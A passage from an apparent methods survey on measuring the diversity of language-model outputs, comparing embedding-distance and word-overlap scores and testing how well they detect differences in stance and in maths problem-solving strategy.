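$$\text{PLDiv} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{\text{links}} w^2$$

An exact repeat adds a link of length 0, so it adds nothing to the score. Set P from the section on formulas has two unrelated ideas with five responses each. Its network needs only one link of length 1, so its PLDiv is 0.25. Set Q, which has ten partly overlapping responses, needs nine links of length 0.5 and scores 0.56. PLDiv ranks Q higher, as the Vendi Score does. But PLDiv would also be 0.25 for a set with one idea repeated nine times and another that appears once, so the score doesn't show when one idea dominates.

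This mattered for the story endings, where PLDiv matched human ratings less closely than other formulas did. Ba and colleagues found that 118 of the 203 story sets contained at least one exact repeat. The number of different endings in a set, which requires no encoder to compute, correlated at 0.82 with the human ratings. For completions and replies, the same count had correlations of 0.68 and 0.62.

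If many sets contain exact repeats, a score can look good against human ratings just by detecting them. Ba and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 85 story sets in which all ten endings were different.

| Encoder | PLDiv | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large-NLI (the original) | 0.590 | 0.572 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 0.590 | 0.562 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.549 | 0.541 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.626 | 0.593 |
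| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.613 | 0.585 |

The newer encoders barely improve on the original, and two of them do no better or slightly worse. PLDiv has a small lead over the Vendi Score with every encoder. This is weak evidence that PLDiv is the better formula, because there are only 85 sets and the analysis was planned after the first results came in. Ba and colleagues didn't include mean pairwise distance in the comparison.

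Correlations of 0.55 to 0.63 are moderate. They probably understate how well the scores work in general, because removing the sets with repeats also removed most of the sets that are easiest to recognise as repetitive. But they are realistic for sets in which all the responses are at least slightly different.

### Using models to check a sample of pairs

Collecting ten human ratings for each of 200 sets is expensive, so some researchers use language models as raters. Kong and colleagues did this to check the distances they measured between ten-round stretches of conversation. They sampled 200 pairs of stretches across the full range of distances. Two frontier models rated how similar each pair was in overall meaning and whether its main topics overlapped. The models didn't see the embeddings or distances, so they couldn't copy the score. Rank correlations measured how well the ratings agreed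 with the distances.

This design is easy to copy, and it tests the encoder on the researcher's own texts rather than on story endings from 2020. One weakness is that the raters are language models, which may share an encoder's tendency to rate texts on one subject as similar, so people should rate at least some of the pairs.

The wide range of distances also makes the test easier. Almost any rater can tell a near-duplicate from a change of subject, but research claims often depend on much smaller differences. In Kong and colleagues' longest conversations, the average distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was 0.19. To show that 0.19 is meaningfully different from 0.25, a researcher would need pairs with distances in that range.

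Kong and colleagues compared model conversations with Reddit discussions on the same topics, using equal amounts of text. The embedding distance from the start of a discussion was 0.14 higher for people than for models. This shows that the encoder can register more movement on these topics than the models produced, although people on Reddit also respond to different rules and to outside events.

### Which word-overlap scores to report

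Word-overlap scores remain useful alongside an encoder because they measure form directly and need no training data. But there are so many that it is hard to choose among them. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares nine scores on news summaries by six language models and recommends a short list.

The most useful one is the compression ratio. A researcher joins all the outputs into one file and compresses it with gzip, a common program that replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence:

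$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{original size}}{\text{compressed size}}$$

If 30 kilobytes of text shrink to 12, the ratio is 2.5, and if they shrink to 10, it is 3. A higher ratio means more repetition and so less diversity. Gzip only detects repeats within 32 kilobytes of each other, so repeats that are farther apart in a large file can go undetected.

The compression ratio correlated strongly with most of the scores that count different words or word sequences, so reporting several of these adds little information. The paper recommends adding three others that overlap less with it:

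- **Part-of-speech compression ratio** replaces every word with its grammatical category, such as noun or verb, before compressing the text. It detects repeated sentence patterns even when the words differ, and it found the most differences between human and model summaries.
- **Self-repetition** counts how often four-word sequences from one output appear in the others, so it detects stock phrases.
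- **Self-BLEU** had only a weak correlation with the compression ratio and was the least affected by length.

Speed is another reason to use compression. The paper estimates that self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take 48 to 800 hours for about 50,000 training instructions. Mean pairwise distance avoids this problem because it can be computed from the sum of the vectors, without comparing every pair.

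The paper also tested an average of BERTScore, which compares texts by matching the embeddings of their tokens. For one news collection, this average ranged only from 0.667 to 0.702 across all the sets of human and model texts, and the paper concludes that it is of limited use. But each set of summaries covered the same articles, so the sets should have been about equally varied in content, and a measure of content should show little difference between them. The range may also be narrow because BERTScore gives fairly high scores even to unrelated texts, and most of the pairs were summaries of unrelated articles.

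### Why length matters for word-overlap scores too

Longer texts repeat more words, so they look less diverse on most word-overlap scores. In one news collection, full articles averaged 452 words and had a compression ratio of 2.62, while their first three sentences averaged 76 words and had a ratio of 2.37. The same journalists wrote both, so the difference isn't evidence that the full articles are less original.

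Controlling for length can change which model looks most repetitive. StableLM wrote the longest summaries and had the highest compression ratio, 2.72, compared with 2.54 for Llama-2. After the researchers cut every summary to the length of the shortest one for the same article, Llama-2 had the highest ratio by far, 2.96, and StableLM's fell to 2.39.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* therefore recommends always reporting length with these scores and warns that scores for texts of different lengths aren't meaningfully comparable. Truncation solves this within a single study, but if a new model writes even shorter summaries, all the published scores have to be recomputed, which is impossible without the original outputs.

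With many encoders, longer answers also score lower on embedding distance. If one model writes longer answers and looks less diverse on both kinds of score, length alone might explain the agreement.

### Unequal numbers of answers

The number of answers can bias a word-overlap score even when the answers are the same length. Davey and colleagues faced this problem when they compared 23 models with people in 13 languages, because they had 50 answers from each model to each of 390 prompts but only about three human answers per prompt.

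Distinct-n pools all the answers, and the share of different words falls as the pool grows. Suppose each answer has 60 words, all different, with 20 shared by every answer and 40 found in no other answer. Three answers contain 140 different words out of 180, so distinct-1 is 0.78. Fifty answers contain 2,020 different words out of 3,000, so distinct-1 is 0.67. The fifty answers look more repetitive, although any two answers share 20 words in both sets.

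Davey and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing answers in pairs. For each pair, they took the sets of four-character sequences, $G_i$ and $G_j$, and divided the number of shared sequences by the total number of different ones:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{|G_i \cap G_j|}{|G_i \cup G_j|}$$

The average over all pairs doesn't systematically rise or fall with the number of answers. If the example were scored on whole words instead of characters, every pair would score 20/100, or 0.2, whether there were three answers or fifty. The scoring uses characters because Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words. Averaging over pairs doesn't remove the noise, however, so a human average based on three answers is much less certain than a model average based on 50.

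On this measure, two answers from the same model had a similarity of 0.275, compared with 0.133 for answers from two people. The model answers were about four times as long, so Davey and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the first 500 characters of each answer. The gap hardly changed, falling from 0.141 to 0.138. It also remained when they embedded the shortened answers with the encoder BGE-M3.

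The character measure and the main encoder agreed on whether the model or the people were more varied in 97.7% of the 299 combinations of model and language.

The measures agreed much less on which languages have the largest gaps. Basque had the smallest gap on every measure. For the other 12 languages, different encoders gave similar rankings (correlations of 0.76 to 0.85), but the correlation between the embedding and character rankings was only 0.38 and not statistically significant. A claim that models are especially repetitive in Russian, for example, would need more evidence than a claim that they are repetitive overall.

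The choice of comparison also affects the size of the gap, because it sets 50 answers from one model against answers from several people. When Davey and colleagues used answers from different models, the gap in average embedding similarity fell from 0.200 to 0.093, though it remained in every one of the 13 languages except Basque. They defend the one-model comparison by arguing that many people consult the same model, which is a good reason to use it when studying a model's influence on its users.

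### Reading the two scores together

An embedding-distance score and a word-overlap score are more informative together than separately. The table shows the four possible combinations of high and low diversity, using invented answers to the question "What should I give a friend who gardens?" "High" means little overlap in the word-overlap column and a large distance in the embedding-distance column.

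| Word-overlap diversity | Embedding diversity | Example | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | "Sharp secateurs." / "Take them to see Dutch tulips." | Different ideas in different words |
| High | Low | "Sharp secateurs." / "A good pair of pruning shears." | One idea in different words |
| Low | High | "Give them a bag of compost." / "Give them a night of opera." | Different ideas in the same sentence pattern |
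| Low | Low | "Give them a bag of compost." / "Give them a sack of compost." | One idea in nearly the same words |

"High" and "low" are relative to another group of answers, such as those from a second model. Both groups should come from the same prompts and contain answers of similar length. For pooled scores, they should also contain equal numbers of answers. Each combination of high and low results also has a less obvious explanation that the researcher should rule out.

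High scores on both measures can mean real variety or a breakdown in the writing. In Davey and colleagues' study, the very small model Gemma-3 270M looked diverse in Japanese and Basque, but it was producing incoherent strings of characters. Screening the text first and reading a sample will usually show which it is.

Karouzos and colleagues found **high word-overlap diversity with low embedding diversity** in Olmo 3's stories. Kong and colleagues found the same pattern in their long conversations, where the vocabulary kept growing while the distance from the first ten rounds levelled off. Both groups concluded that the models were using new words for much the same content. The test with paraphrase sets makes this a reasonable interpretation for short, coherent text. For long answers, the encoder's response to length could also produce the pattern. Near-random text at a very high temperature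 could produce it too.

**Low word-overlap diversity with high embedding diversity** often comes from a template, such as when a model begins every suggestion the same way. It can also come from degenerate text. Kong and colleagues tested 13 kinds of intervention, and only one, reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for diverse output, significantly increased the distance between conversations. When they read the transcripts, they found that the conversations were far apart because each had got stuck repeating different nonsense.

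**Low scores on both measures** are the most convincing sign that a model is repeating itself, because two very different methods give the same result. The most likely alternative explanation is that the prompt left little room for variation, for example because the question has only one good answer or the instructions require a fixed format.

### Choosing the scores in advance

With so many encoders and formulas available, a researcher could try several and report only the one that supports the desired conclusion. If 11 unrelated scores each had a 5% chance of showing a false effect, the chance that at least one would do so is $1 - 0.95^{11}$, or 43%. The real figure would be lower because diversity scores are correlated.

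In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) chose 11 diversity scores before they began. Seven used encoders, including two built for writing style, and four measured word overlap or compression. The authors argue that diversity can't be observed directly and that each score captures only one part of it, so they looked for a pattern across all 11 instead of relying on a single result.

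They ran two experiments in which some participants wrote alone and others had an AI assistant. In the first, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the second, 400 wrote product pitches. Half of each group could earn a bonus for originality and half for technical quality. Across both experiments and both kinds of bonus, the encoders gave 28 comparisons between assisted and unassisted writing, and the assisted texts were significantly more alike in 19.

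The assistant's first full drafts of the stories were much more alike than human stories on both word-overlap and embedding scores. By the time participants had finished editing, the difference in word overlap had almost disappeared, but most of the encoders still showed one. Jo and Raghavan suggest that people had changed the wording while keeping much of the narrative structure and style. A researcher who used only word-overlap scores might have concluded that editing had made the stories about as varied as human ones.

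They then based the rest of their analysis on the encoders because they cared more about narrative and style than wording. That choice is easier to trust because they had committed to all 11 scores and reported the word-overlap results that didn't show an effect.

A suite of scores can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 19 significant results out of 28 come from encoders that were applied to the same texts and tend to agree, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. Adding five similar encoders would make the count look more impressive without testing anything new. It is better to choose a few scores that measure different things, such as one encoder for meaning, one for style, and the compression ratio. The plan should also state which score the researcher will use to answer the main question and what they will conclude if the others disagree.

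## Testing whether the score detects differences in stance

Embedding-distance scores are poor at detecting disagreement. Answers for and against a proposal share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so encoders tend to place them close together. A set of answers split evenly between the two sides may score barely higher than a unanimous one.

The tests with human-written sets don't reveal this problem. Tevet and Berant's workers could vary the content of their responses freely, and an encoder can probably detect a new event or subject more easily than a reversed opinion.

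### Why opposing texts lie close together

Answers A and D in the traffic example are such a pair, and an encoder trained to match texts by subject is unlikely to place them far apart.

Adding "not" to a sentence can even move its embedding less than adding a phrase that hardly changes the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder. The original 44-word sentence says that additional funding "may be available" for some university grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98.

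This is one sentence pair, not a systematic test, and the sentence is long. A single word might more strongly affect the vector of a short statement such as "Tolls are not fair".

### Asking an encoder for one side of an argument

In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested many more texts. They gave three encoders search queries that combined a claim with an instruction to find arguments either supporting or attacking it. They then retrieved the arguments whose embeddings had the highest cosine similarity to the query's embedding.

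Qwen3-Embedding-8B was the best of the three encoders. On one set of arguments, 39.7% of what it returned was about the right claim but took the wrong side. If the set contained equal numbers of supporting and attacking arguments, an encoder that ignored stance would return the wrong side about half the time, so Qwen3 did only somewhat better.

To find out why, Sparacino and colleagues removed words from the queries one at a time. Removing a stance word such as "supporting" should make a query more similar to arguments on the wrong side. With Qwen3, the similarity rose by only 0.036 on average. The claim's words accounted for 75% of the total change in similarity, and the instruction's words accounted for the rest.

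They then fine-tuned the encoders on sets of three texts: a query, an argument on the requested side, and an argument on the other side of the same claim. This cut Qwen3's wrong-stance rate from 39.7% to 2%, but it also made the encoder worse at recognising topics. On another set of arguments, written by GPT-5, the share of results that were on the requested side of a *different* claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%.

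Adding off-topic arguments to the training data as further wrong answers, along with artificially reversed arguments, partly fixed this. On a third set, Qwen3's off-topic rate fell from 11.7% to 7.8%. The smaller encoders couldn't do both tasks well. When Instructor-XL was trained with the off-topic arguments, its wrong-stance rate rose again, from 17.5% to 31.4%.

Compressing each text into a single vector is only part of the problem. Sparacino and colleagues also tried a reranker, a model that reads the query and the argument together, and it lowered Qwen3's original wrong-stance rate only to 38.5%.

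All of this evidence comes from retrieval tests, so applying it to diversity scores is an inference. The stance of a search query may depend on a single word, whereas a diversity score compares whole arguments. Opposing arguments often cite different facts and values, which could make them easier to separate. A loss of topic sensitivity would also matter less for a set of responses, because they all answer the same prompt.

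### Comparing opinions with each other

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested this more directly in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*. They started with opinions people had written on online deliberation platforms and in surveys, about subjects such as abortion, Brexit and the minimum wage. For each opinion, GPT-4o wrote one version that kept the wording but reversed the stance, and another that kept the stance but used different words. An encoder passed if it placed the original closer to the version with the same stance.

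In one case, the original said that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. The reversed version changed "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place", but otherwise repeated the original. The agreeing version spoke of secular legislation without religious influence. With the sentence-T5-XL encoder, the reversed version had a similarity of 0.87 to the original, and the agreeing version had a similarity of 0.82.

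The table shows the results for 875 such cases and for a test on natural data. In the natural-data test, the encoder used a participant's own text to predict which of two existing statements that participant had rated more highly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in both tests.

| Encoder | Reversed or reworded | Natural statements |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 48.3% | 65.2% |
| e5-large-v2 | 26.7% | 60.4% |
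| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 8.2% | 57.8% |
| BGE-large | 6.3% | 59.2% |

With mpnet and BGE, which diversity researchers often use, the opposing text was closer more than nine times out of ten. The encoder that appeared least affected by text length is one of the worst at detecting differences in stance.

The evidence in favour of the score comes from the natural data. On two of the platforms, participants voted on other people's statements. Blair and colleagues sorted these statements into five equal groups by their similarity to the voter's own text. With all four encoders, approval rose steadily with similarity and was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the most similar group than in the least similar.

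To explain how both results can be true, they split the embedding space into the few directions that carry stance, $S$, and all the others, $T$. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is then the sum of two parts:

$$\cos(u,v) = u_S \cdot v_S + u_T \cdot v_T.$$

Reversing an opinion lowers the first part, and rewording it lowers the second. If the second part varies more, rewording lowers the cosine more than disagreeing does. In ordinary debate the two parts tend to be correlated, because people who agree often use similar words. The cosine can therefore predict agreement without responding much to stance.

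The test doesn't fully support Blair and colleagues' conclusion that the signal in natural data comes almost entirely from wording and other features that correlate with stance. The rewritten versions make wording and stance conflict as much as possible, so the failures show that wording affects the score more than stance does, not that stance has no effect. A test in which both versions differed equally from the original in wording would show how much stance contributes on its own.

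The result for the natural data is more relevant when a model's answers for and against a policy use different arguments and vocabulary. If the model instead fills in one template ("This policy is fair because..." or "This policy is unfair because..."), its answers resemble the reversed versions, and the score is likely to miss the disagreement.

### What a split of opinion does to the score

Stance might add little to a diversity score. Suppose that, among ten answers to a yes-or-no question, any two have a similarity of 0.85 if they take the same side and 0.82 if they take opposite sides. This case is favourable because the encoder at least puts opposing answers further apart.

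If $k$ answers say yes, $k(10-k)$ of the 45 pairs contain a disagreement, and each disagreement adds 0.03 to the pair's distance. The mean pairwise distance is

$$D = 0.15 + 0.03 \times \frac{k(10-k)}{45}.$$

| Split | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0.150 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.156 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.164 |
| 5 to 5 | 0.167 |

The scores for a unanimous set and an evenly split set differ by only 0.017. A unanimous set with slightly more varied wording, where every pair has a similarity of 0.83, would score 0.170 and look more diverse than the even split. A difference in length between two models' answers could also easily hide an effect this small.

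The Vendi Score doesn't solve the problem, since it is 2.00 for the unanimous set and 2.11 for the even split. Someone who took the effective number literally might conclude that the unanimous set contained two opinions.

In the religion example, the score ranks the two pairs backwards. The distance between the original and its reversal is 0.13, while the distance between the original and its paraphrase is 0.18.

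Researchers can run the same check on their own data before making a claim about opinions. They can write a reversed and a reworded version of about fifty responses and count how often the reworded version is closer to the original than the reversed one is. If it rarely is, the distance is not evidence about stance. Comparing real responses on the same side with real responses on opposite sides is also useful, because the rewritten versions are harder to tell apart by stance than most natural text.

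### Extracting opinions before embedding them

One alternative is to remove everything except opinions before computing the score. Yao (2026) did this in *More Is Not More* to find out which prompts make language models express more varied views. Seven chat models answered 100 questions on subjects such as religion, gender politics and economic systems. Another language model then extracted each statement that someone could agree or disagree with, leaving out facts, practical advice, hedging and descriptions of the speaker. Yao embedded these statements and computed their mean pairwise distance.

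Extraction makes answers in different formats comparable. For example, about 40% of contributions to group discussions between models contained phrases of acknowledgement, compared with 1.5% of independent answers. Without extraction, these phrases would affect the distances.

Telling a model to answer as a person with a particular occupation raised the distance for all seven models, by 0.03 to 0.08. The increase was about 2.5 times that from the best of four simpler methods, which included a higher temperature and an instruction to consider diverse perspectives.

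Yao checked 398 extracted statements and judged 98.2% of them correct. The ranking of the 19 main prompting conditions and two variants changed little with the encoder. Rankings from the main encoder correlated at 0.88 to 0.96 with those from two others, though the correlations for individual questions were lower, at 0.67 to 0.78.

These figures show reliability, not validity. Accurate extraction doesn't stop an encoder from placing "Tolls are fair" next to "Tolls are unfair".

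Pooling the statements also removes the link between each statement and the answer it came from. On average, 20 answers to a question generated without a persona produced 338 statements, or about 17 per answer. If all 20 answers listed the same points for and against a policy, the statements could be far apart even though every answer took the same balanced position.

Yao asked people to compare 42 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was written with only an occupation and the other with added details such as age and location. Raters found a broader range of viewpoints in the occupation-only answer in 38.1% of judgements, and in the answer with added details in 28.6%. This matches the finding that extra details often didn't raise the distance, but the difference between the two percentages wasn't statistically significant, and agreement between the raters was modest (an alpha of 0.298,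 where 1 is perfect agreement).

In a second comparison, a 150-word biography gave slightly higher distances than an occupation alone on most models. The raters leaned the other way, choosing the occupation-only answer in 44.0% of judgements and the biography answer in 27.4%, though again the difference wasn't significant. Yao suggests that this may be because the raters were told not to count biographical detail as a new viewpoint. If so, such detail may have raised the embedding-based diversity score. Yao says the study does not validate the distance as a measure of opinion.

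### Grouping texts by perspective

Another approach looks at how opinions combine within a text. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, compared book reviews by people with reviews by five language models:

1. Split each review into sentences and embed them.
2. Group similar sentences from the human reviews of a book into *aspects*, such as the pace of the plot.
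3. Describe each review by how many of its sentences belong to each aspect.
4. Sort these descriptions into five groups, called *perspectives*.

They then counted how many of the human aspects and perspectives appeared in the models' reviews. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as a range of invented people, its reviews covered 97.9% of the aspects but only 33.8% of the perspectives, while a separate sample of human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives. Gemini's reviews combined the aspects in much the same way each time. GPT-4.1 mini covered fewer aspects (65.5%) but more perspectives (50.4%), so variety in one doesn't guarantee variety in the other.

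A perspective in this sense is a mixture of subjects, not a stance. Two readers who discuss the plot and the ending equally could share a perspective even if one loved the book and the other hated it. Whether the method separates them depends on the sentence embeddings, which have the weaknesses described above. In one error that Majer and colleagues found, the program grouped enthusiastic recommendations with a sentence doubting that a book deserved its place on recommended lists.

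In a test of the aspect groups, GPT-4.1 had to pick out the one sentence that didn't belong with four others. It succeeded 72.4% to 94.6% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that the groups have coherent topics, but we can learn little from it about whether the sentences in a group agree.

The low perspective coverage might also partly reflect review length. Majer and colleagues define a perspective by the *share* of a review's sentences about each aspect, but they describe using *counts* to build the groups. Longer reviews have higher counts, so the program may have sorted reviews partly by length. A model whose reviews were all about equally long would then cover few perspectives, whatever opinions they expressed. The choice of five groups is also arbitrary, and a different number could change the percentages.

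The same study includes a simpler measure of stance that avoids these problems, the rating of one to five stars given with each review. The standard deviation of the ratings was 1.30 for humans, 0.57 for GPT-4.1 mini with a plain prompt, and 0.98 for Gemini 2.5 with the invented people. The models' ratings therefore varied less than people's, and this result doesn't depend on an encoder.

### Recording the stance on each issue

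For questions without a rating scale, *From Argumentation to Deliberation* (2025) proposes recording a text's stance on several concepts. The researcher lists the concepts that matter for a debate and gives each argument a 1 for each concept it favours, −1 for each it opposes and 0 for each on which it is neutral. Two arguments agree on a concept if they have the same non-zero value and disagree if their values have opposite signs.

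With the concepts "toll" and "more buses", traffic answers A and B are both (1, 0), C is (0, 1) and D is (−1, 0). The paraphrases A and B get identical vectors, while A and D, which have nearly identical wording, get opposite ones. Embeddings tend to get both cases wrong. However, someone has to choose the concepts, and the vectors omit any stance on a concept missing from the list. A person or a model also has to assign the values correctly.

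### Training an encoder to separate perspectives

Researchers can also retrain an encoder so that distance reflects disagreement. Kim, Mau and Vesey (2025), in *Perspective Dial*, collected posts by football fans and labelled each one pro-Real Madrid, pro-Barcelona or neutral. They trained the encoder to give a similarity of 1 to two posts from the same group, 0 to two posts from opposing groups and 0.35 to a neutral post and a partisan one.

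Before training, new pro-Madrid posts had the same average similarity, 0.61, to the pro-Madrid posts and the pro-Barcelona posts. After training, it rose to 0.79 for the pro-Madrid posts and fell to 0.32 for the pro-Barcelona ones.

The method failed on opinion pieces about the 2024 US presidential election, where training made the result worse. After training, new left-leaning texts were closer to the right-leaning training texts (similarity 0.62) than to the left-leaning ones (0.53). Before training, they had been slightly closer to the left-leaning ones (0.45 compared with 0.43). Kim and colleagues suggest using more texts that cover the full range of each perspective. Both datasets were small, and the labels reflect the researchers' own reading. An encoder trained this way also needs new labels for every topic.

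Blair and colleagues tried to avoid the need for topic-by-topic labels by training on reversed and reworded opinions like those in their test. In terms of their formula, this teaches the encoder to give the second part of the cosine a weight $\lambda$ below 1:

$$\text{similarity} = u_S \cdot v_S + \lambda\,(u_T \cdot v_T).$$

They prove that any weight of at least 0 but less than 1 gives a lower expected training loss than a weight of 1, if the second part favours the wrong text on average. In practice, training improved predictions of people's preferences across 11 datasets, but the improvement can be small in a particular case. In the religion example, the tuned encoder correctly gave the agreeing version a higher similarity than the reversed version, but only by 0.81 to 0.79.

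A second method keeps the original encoder and uses people's votes on a topic to find the few directions that predict agreement. Discarding the other directions changed the two similarities to 0.99 and −0.74. This is by far the clearest separation, but it requires votes on the topic, which most diversity studies don't have.

### Dropping the embedding score

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, trained models to consider a question from several people's points of view. They first measured diversity by comparing the embeddings of the different opinions, but dropped this measure because it was too sensitive to wording. Their formula may also have contributed to the problem, because it averages cosine similarities but treats the result as a distance. As written, it gives higher scores to more similar opinions.

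They replaced it with an average of eight measures of vocabulary and sentence structure. This average agreed closely with ratings by three doctoral students (0.88 to 0.95), but the eight measures depend on wording even more directly than embeddings do, and none measures stance.

Wang and colleagues' results show that the eight-part score can rise while the number of different options in a model's answer falls. They could count the options because the questions were multiple-choice. On questions about global opinions, the average number of options fell from 1.91 to 1.73 after a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy, while the eight-part score rose by 2 to 11 points out of 100 for all four models they trained. On the other two training tasks, the number of options fell slightly and the score also rose. The two measures can also move together, since adding the eight-part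 score to the reward raised the number of options on global opinions to 2.07.

When a question has a fixed set of positions, counting how many responses take each one is therefore the safer way to measure variety of stance. Embedding distance can still be useful alongside that count, because it may show whether responses on the same side give different reasons.

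## Testing whether the score detects differences in problem-solving strategy

Embedding-distance scores only weakly indicate whether solutions to a maths problem use different approaches. They can usually distinguish a set with one approach from a set with two, but do poorly at distinguishing two from three. This also matters for training, because some researchers now reward models for raising these scores in the hope of getting more varied reasoning.

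Most of the evidence comes from *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), which compares diversity scores with human judgements of approach.

### What counts as a different approach

Lee and colleagues compare only correct solutions to the same problem. Two solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- **Mathematical tools:** one solution uses algebra, for example, and the other uses geometry.
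- **Structural definitions:** the solutions set up the problem differently, such as by defining an auxiliary function or by substituting directly.
- **Representational viewpoint:** one solution places a figure on coordinates, for example, and the other reasons from the figure itself.

Differences in wording, notation, layout or level of detail don't count.

One problem in the data gives a triangle with sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15, and asks for the length of CD, the line that bisects the angle at C. A model produced six correct solutions. All six first calculated that D divides AB into lengths of 5 and 4. Four then applied a standard formula for the length of an angle bisector, one used Stewart's theorem, and one used the law of cosines. The bisector formula doesn't need the lengths 5 and 4, but the solutions that used it still included them. Much of the text is therefore the same in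 all six, and the different approaches appear only in the last few lines.

Lee and colleagues collected human judgments as a reference for 80 pairs of solutions to 20 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Two people from a group of 17 with engineering-related degrees judged each pair. They agreed on 64 pairs (80%), whereas guessing would have produced agreement on about half. The researchers settled the other 16.

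Lee and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 group larger numbers of solutions by approach. This LLM judge matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It disagreed on only two of the 64 clear pairs, so it matched the researchers' decision on just 6 of the 16 disputed ones. The judge is dependable where people agree, but its exact counts are less certain because some solutions are hard for anyone to classify. The researchers also told it to merge solutions when a difference was doubtful, so the counts may be low. They repeated the steps that used the judge with Claude Sonnet 5 and reached the same conclusions.

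### Setup that all solutions share

The scores fail to detect differences in strategy partly because correct solutions share a lot of text even when their approaches differ. The solutions restate the conditions, take the same first steps and present the answer in the same format.

To measure this overlap, Lee and colleagues computed, for each word in a solution, the share of the problem's correct solutions that contained it. They averaged these shares within each solution, then across the solutions to each problem. The median problem had an overlap of 61.2%. In the half of the problems with more overlap, both cosine distance and a word-overlap score were much worse at separating same-approach pairs from different-approach pairs.

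The 61.2% overstates how much mathematics the solutions share, because ordinary words such as "the" and "we" count too. Each half also contains only ten problems. But a simplified model shows why the effect is plausible. Suppose a solution's vector is a weighted average of a setup vector and an approach vector at right angles to it, and the setup has weight $f$. Two solutions with the same setup and completely unrelated approaches then have a similarity of

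$$\cos = \frac{f^2}{f^2 + (1-f)^2}.$$

The distance between the two solutions falls from 0.69 when the setup has a weight of 0.4 to 0.31 at a weight of 0.6 and 0.06 at 0.8. A complete change of approach barely changes the vector when most of the solution is setup.

### The same approach in different notation

The other reason is that rewording a solution can change its vector more than using a different method does. In one case, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic equation but arranged the algebra differently. A third used a different method, but its notation was much like that of one of the first two. Both cosine distance and the word-overlap score put the two discriminant solutions further apart than the two with similar notation.

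Lee and colleagues tested whether the score detects differences in strategy by rewriting solutions without changing the approach. Light rewrites changed only local wording and notation, such as turning $y = mx + b$ into $mx - y + b = 0$. Heavier rewrites also changed the presentation, for example from detailed explanation to compact equations. The light rewrites alone pushed same-approach pairs further apart than original pairs with different approaches, and the heavier rewrites added little further distance.

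This comparison is demanding because the different-approach pairs came from a single model, which probably wrote them in a consistent style, while the rewrites varied the style on purpose. The result is most relevant to comparisons between models, since one model may simply vary its notation more than another. Tevet and Berant's tests showed that encoders handle paraphrases of everyday sentences much better, but solutions to one maths problem share a subject, a set of quantities and an answer.

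### Telling two approaches from three

A useful score should also detect small differences in the number of approaches. To test this, Lee and colleagues built pairs of four-solution sets in which one set contained exactly one more approach than the other. They call the number of approaches in the less varied set the pair's tier. The solutions, which the judge had already grouped by approach, came from three base models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

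A score's *concordance* is how often it ranks the set with more approaches above the set with fewer. Guessing gives 50%. Lee and colleagues calculated concordance from 500 comparisons per problem, using 57 to 178 problems for each model and tier.

They tested cosine distance with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, two word-overlap scores, and the share of different equations in a set. They also tested a more elaborate score in which a language model breaks each solution into steps and an encoder compares the steps. All five generally did well in Tier 1, which compares one approach with two, but their concordance fell substantially in Tiers 2 and 3.

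Lee and colleagues conclude that the scores detect coarse differences but not approach-level diversity as such. But part of the fall in scores comes from averaging over pairs of solutions. The table shows how the four solutions in each set divide between approaches and how many of their six pairs contain two approaches.

| Tier | Less varied set | More varied set | Different-approach pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
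| 1 | 4 | 2 + 2 | 0 compared with 4 |
| 2 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 1 + 1 | 4 compared with 5 |
| 3 | 2 + 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 5 compared with 6 |

Tier 1 adds four pairs that differ in approach, while each later tier adds only one. Mean pairwise distance would therefore be worse at detecting these differences in the later tiers, even if the encoder's distances depended only on approach and random noise.

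A second test avoids this problem by measuring how often a single pair of solutions with different approaches is further apart than a pair with the same approach. Cosine distance did worst of the three scores for all three models, so averaging doesn't fully explain its weakness. Counting shared two-word sequences did best for two of the models, and the step-by-step score was no better than this simple count. But concordance on single pairs was in about the same range as in Tier 1, so the encoder did pick up some signal. That signal is probably too weak to show when only one pair in six changes.

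The Vendi Score would partly avoid the averaging problem. If the encoder gave pairs of solutions a similarity of 1 when they shared an approach and 0 when they didn't, the score would rise from 1 to 2 in Tier 1, from 2 to 2.8 in Tier 2, and from 2.8 to 4 in Tier 3. It still couldn't recover a difference that the encoder missed.

Changing the encoder didn't help much either. Lee and colleagues tried BGE-M3, an OpenAI encoder and two encoders built for code, which accept long inputs and might handle symbols better. Cosine distance still got worse in Tiers 2 and 3 with all four. The pattern was the same with sets of six solutions and on two other problem collections, one easier than MATH and one harder.

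### Why researchers reward embedding distance

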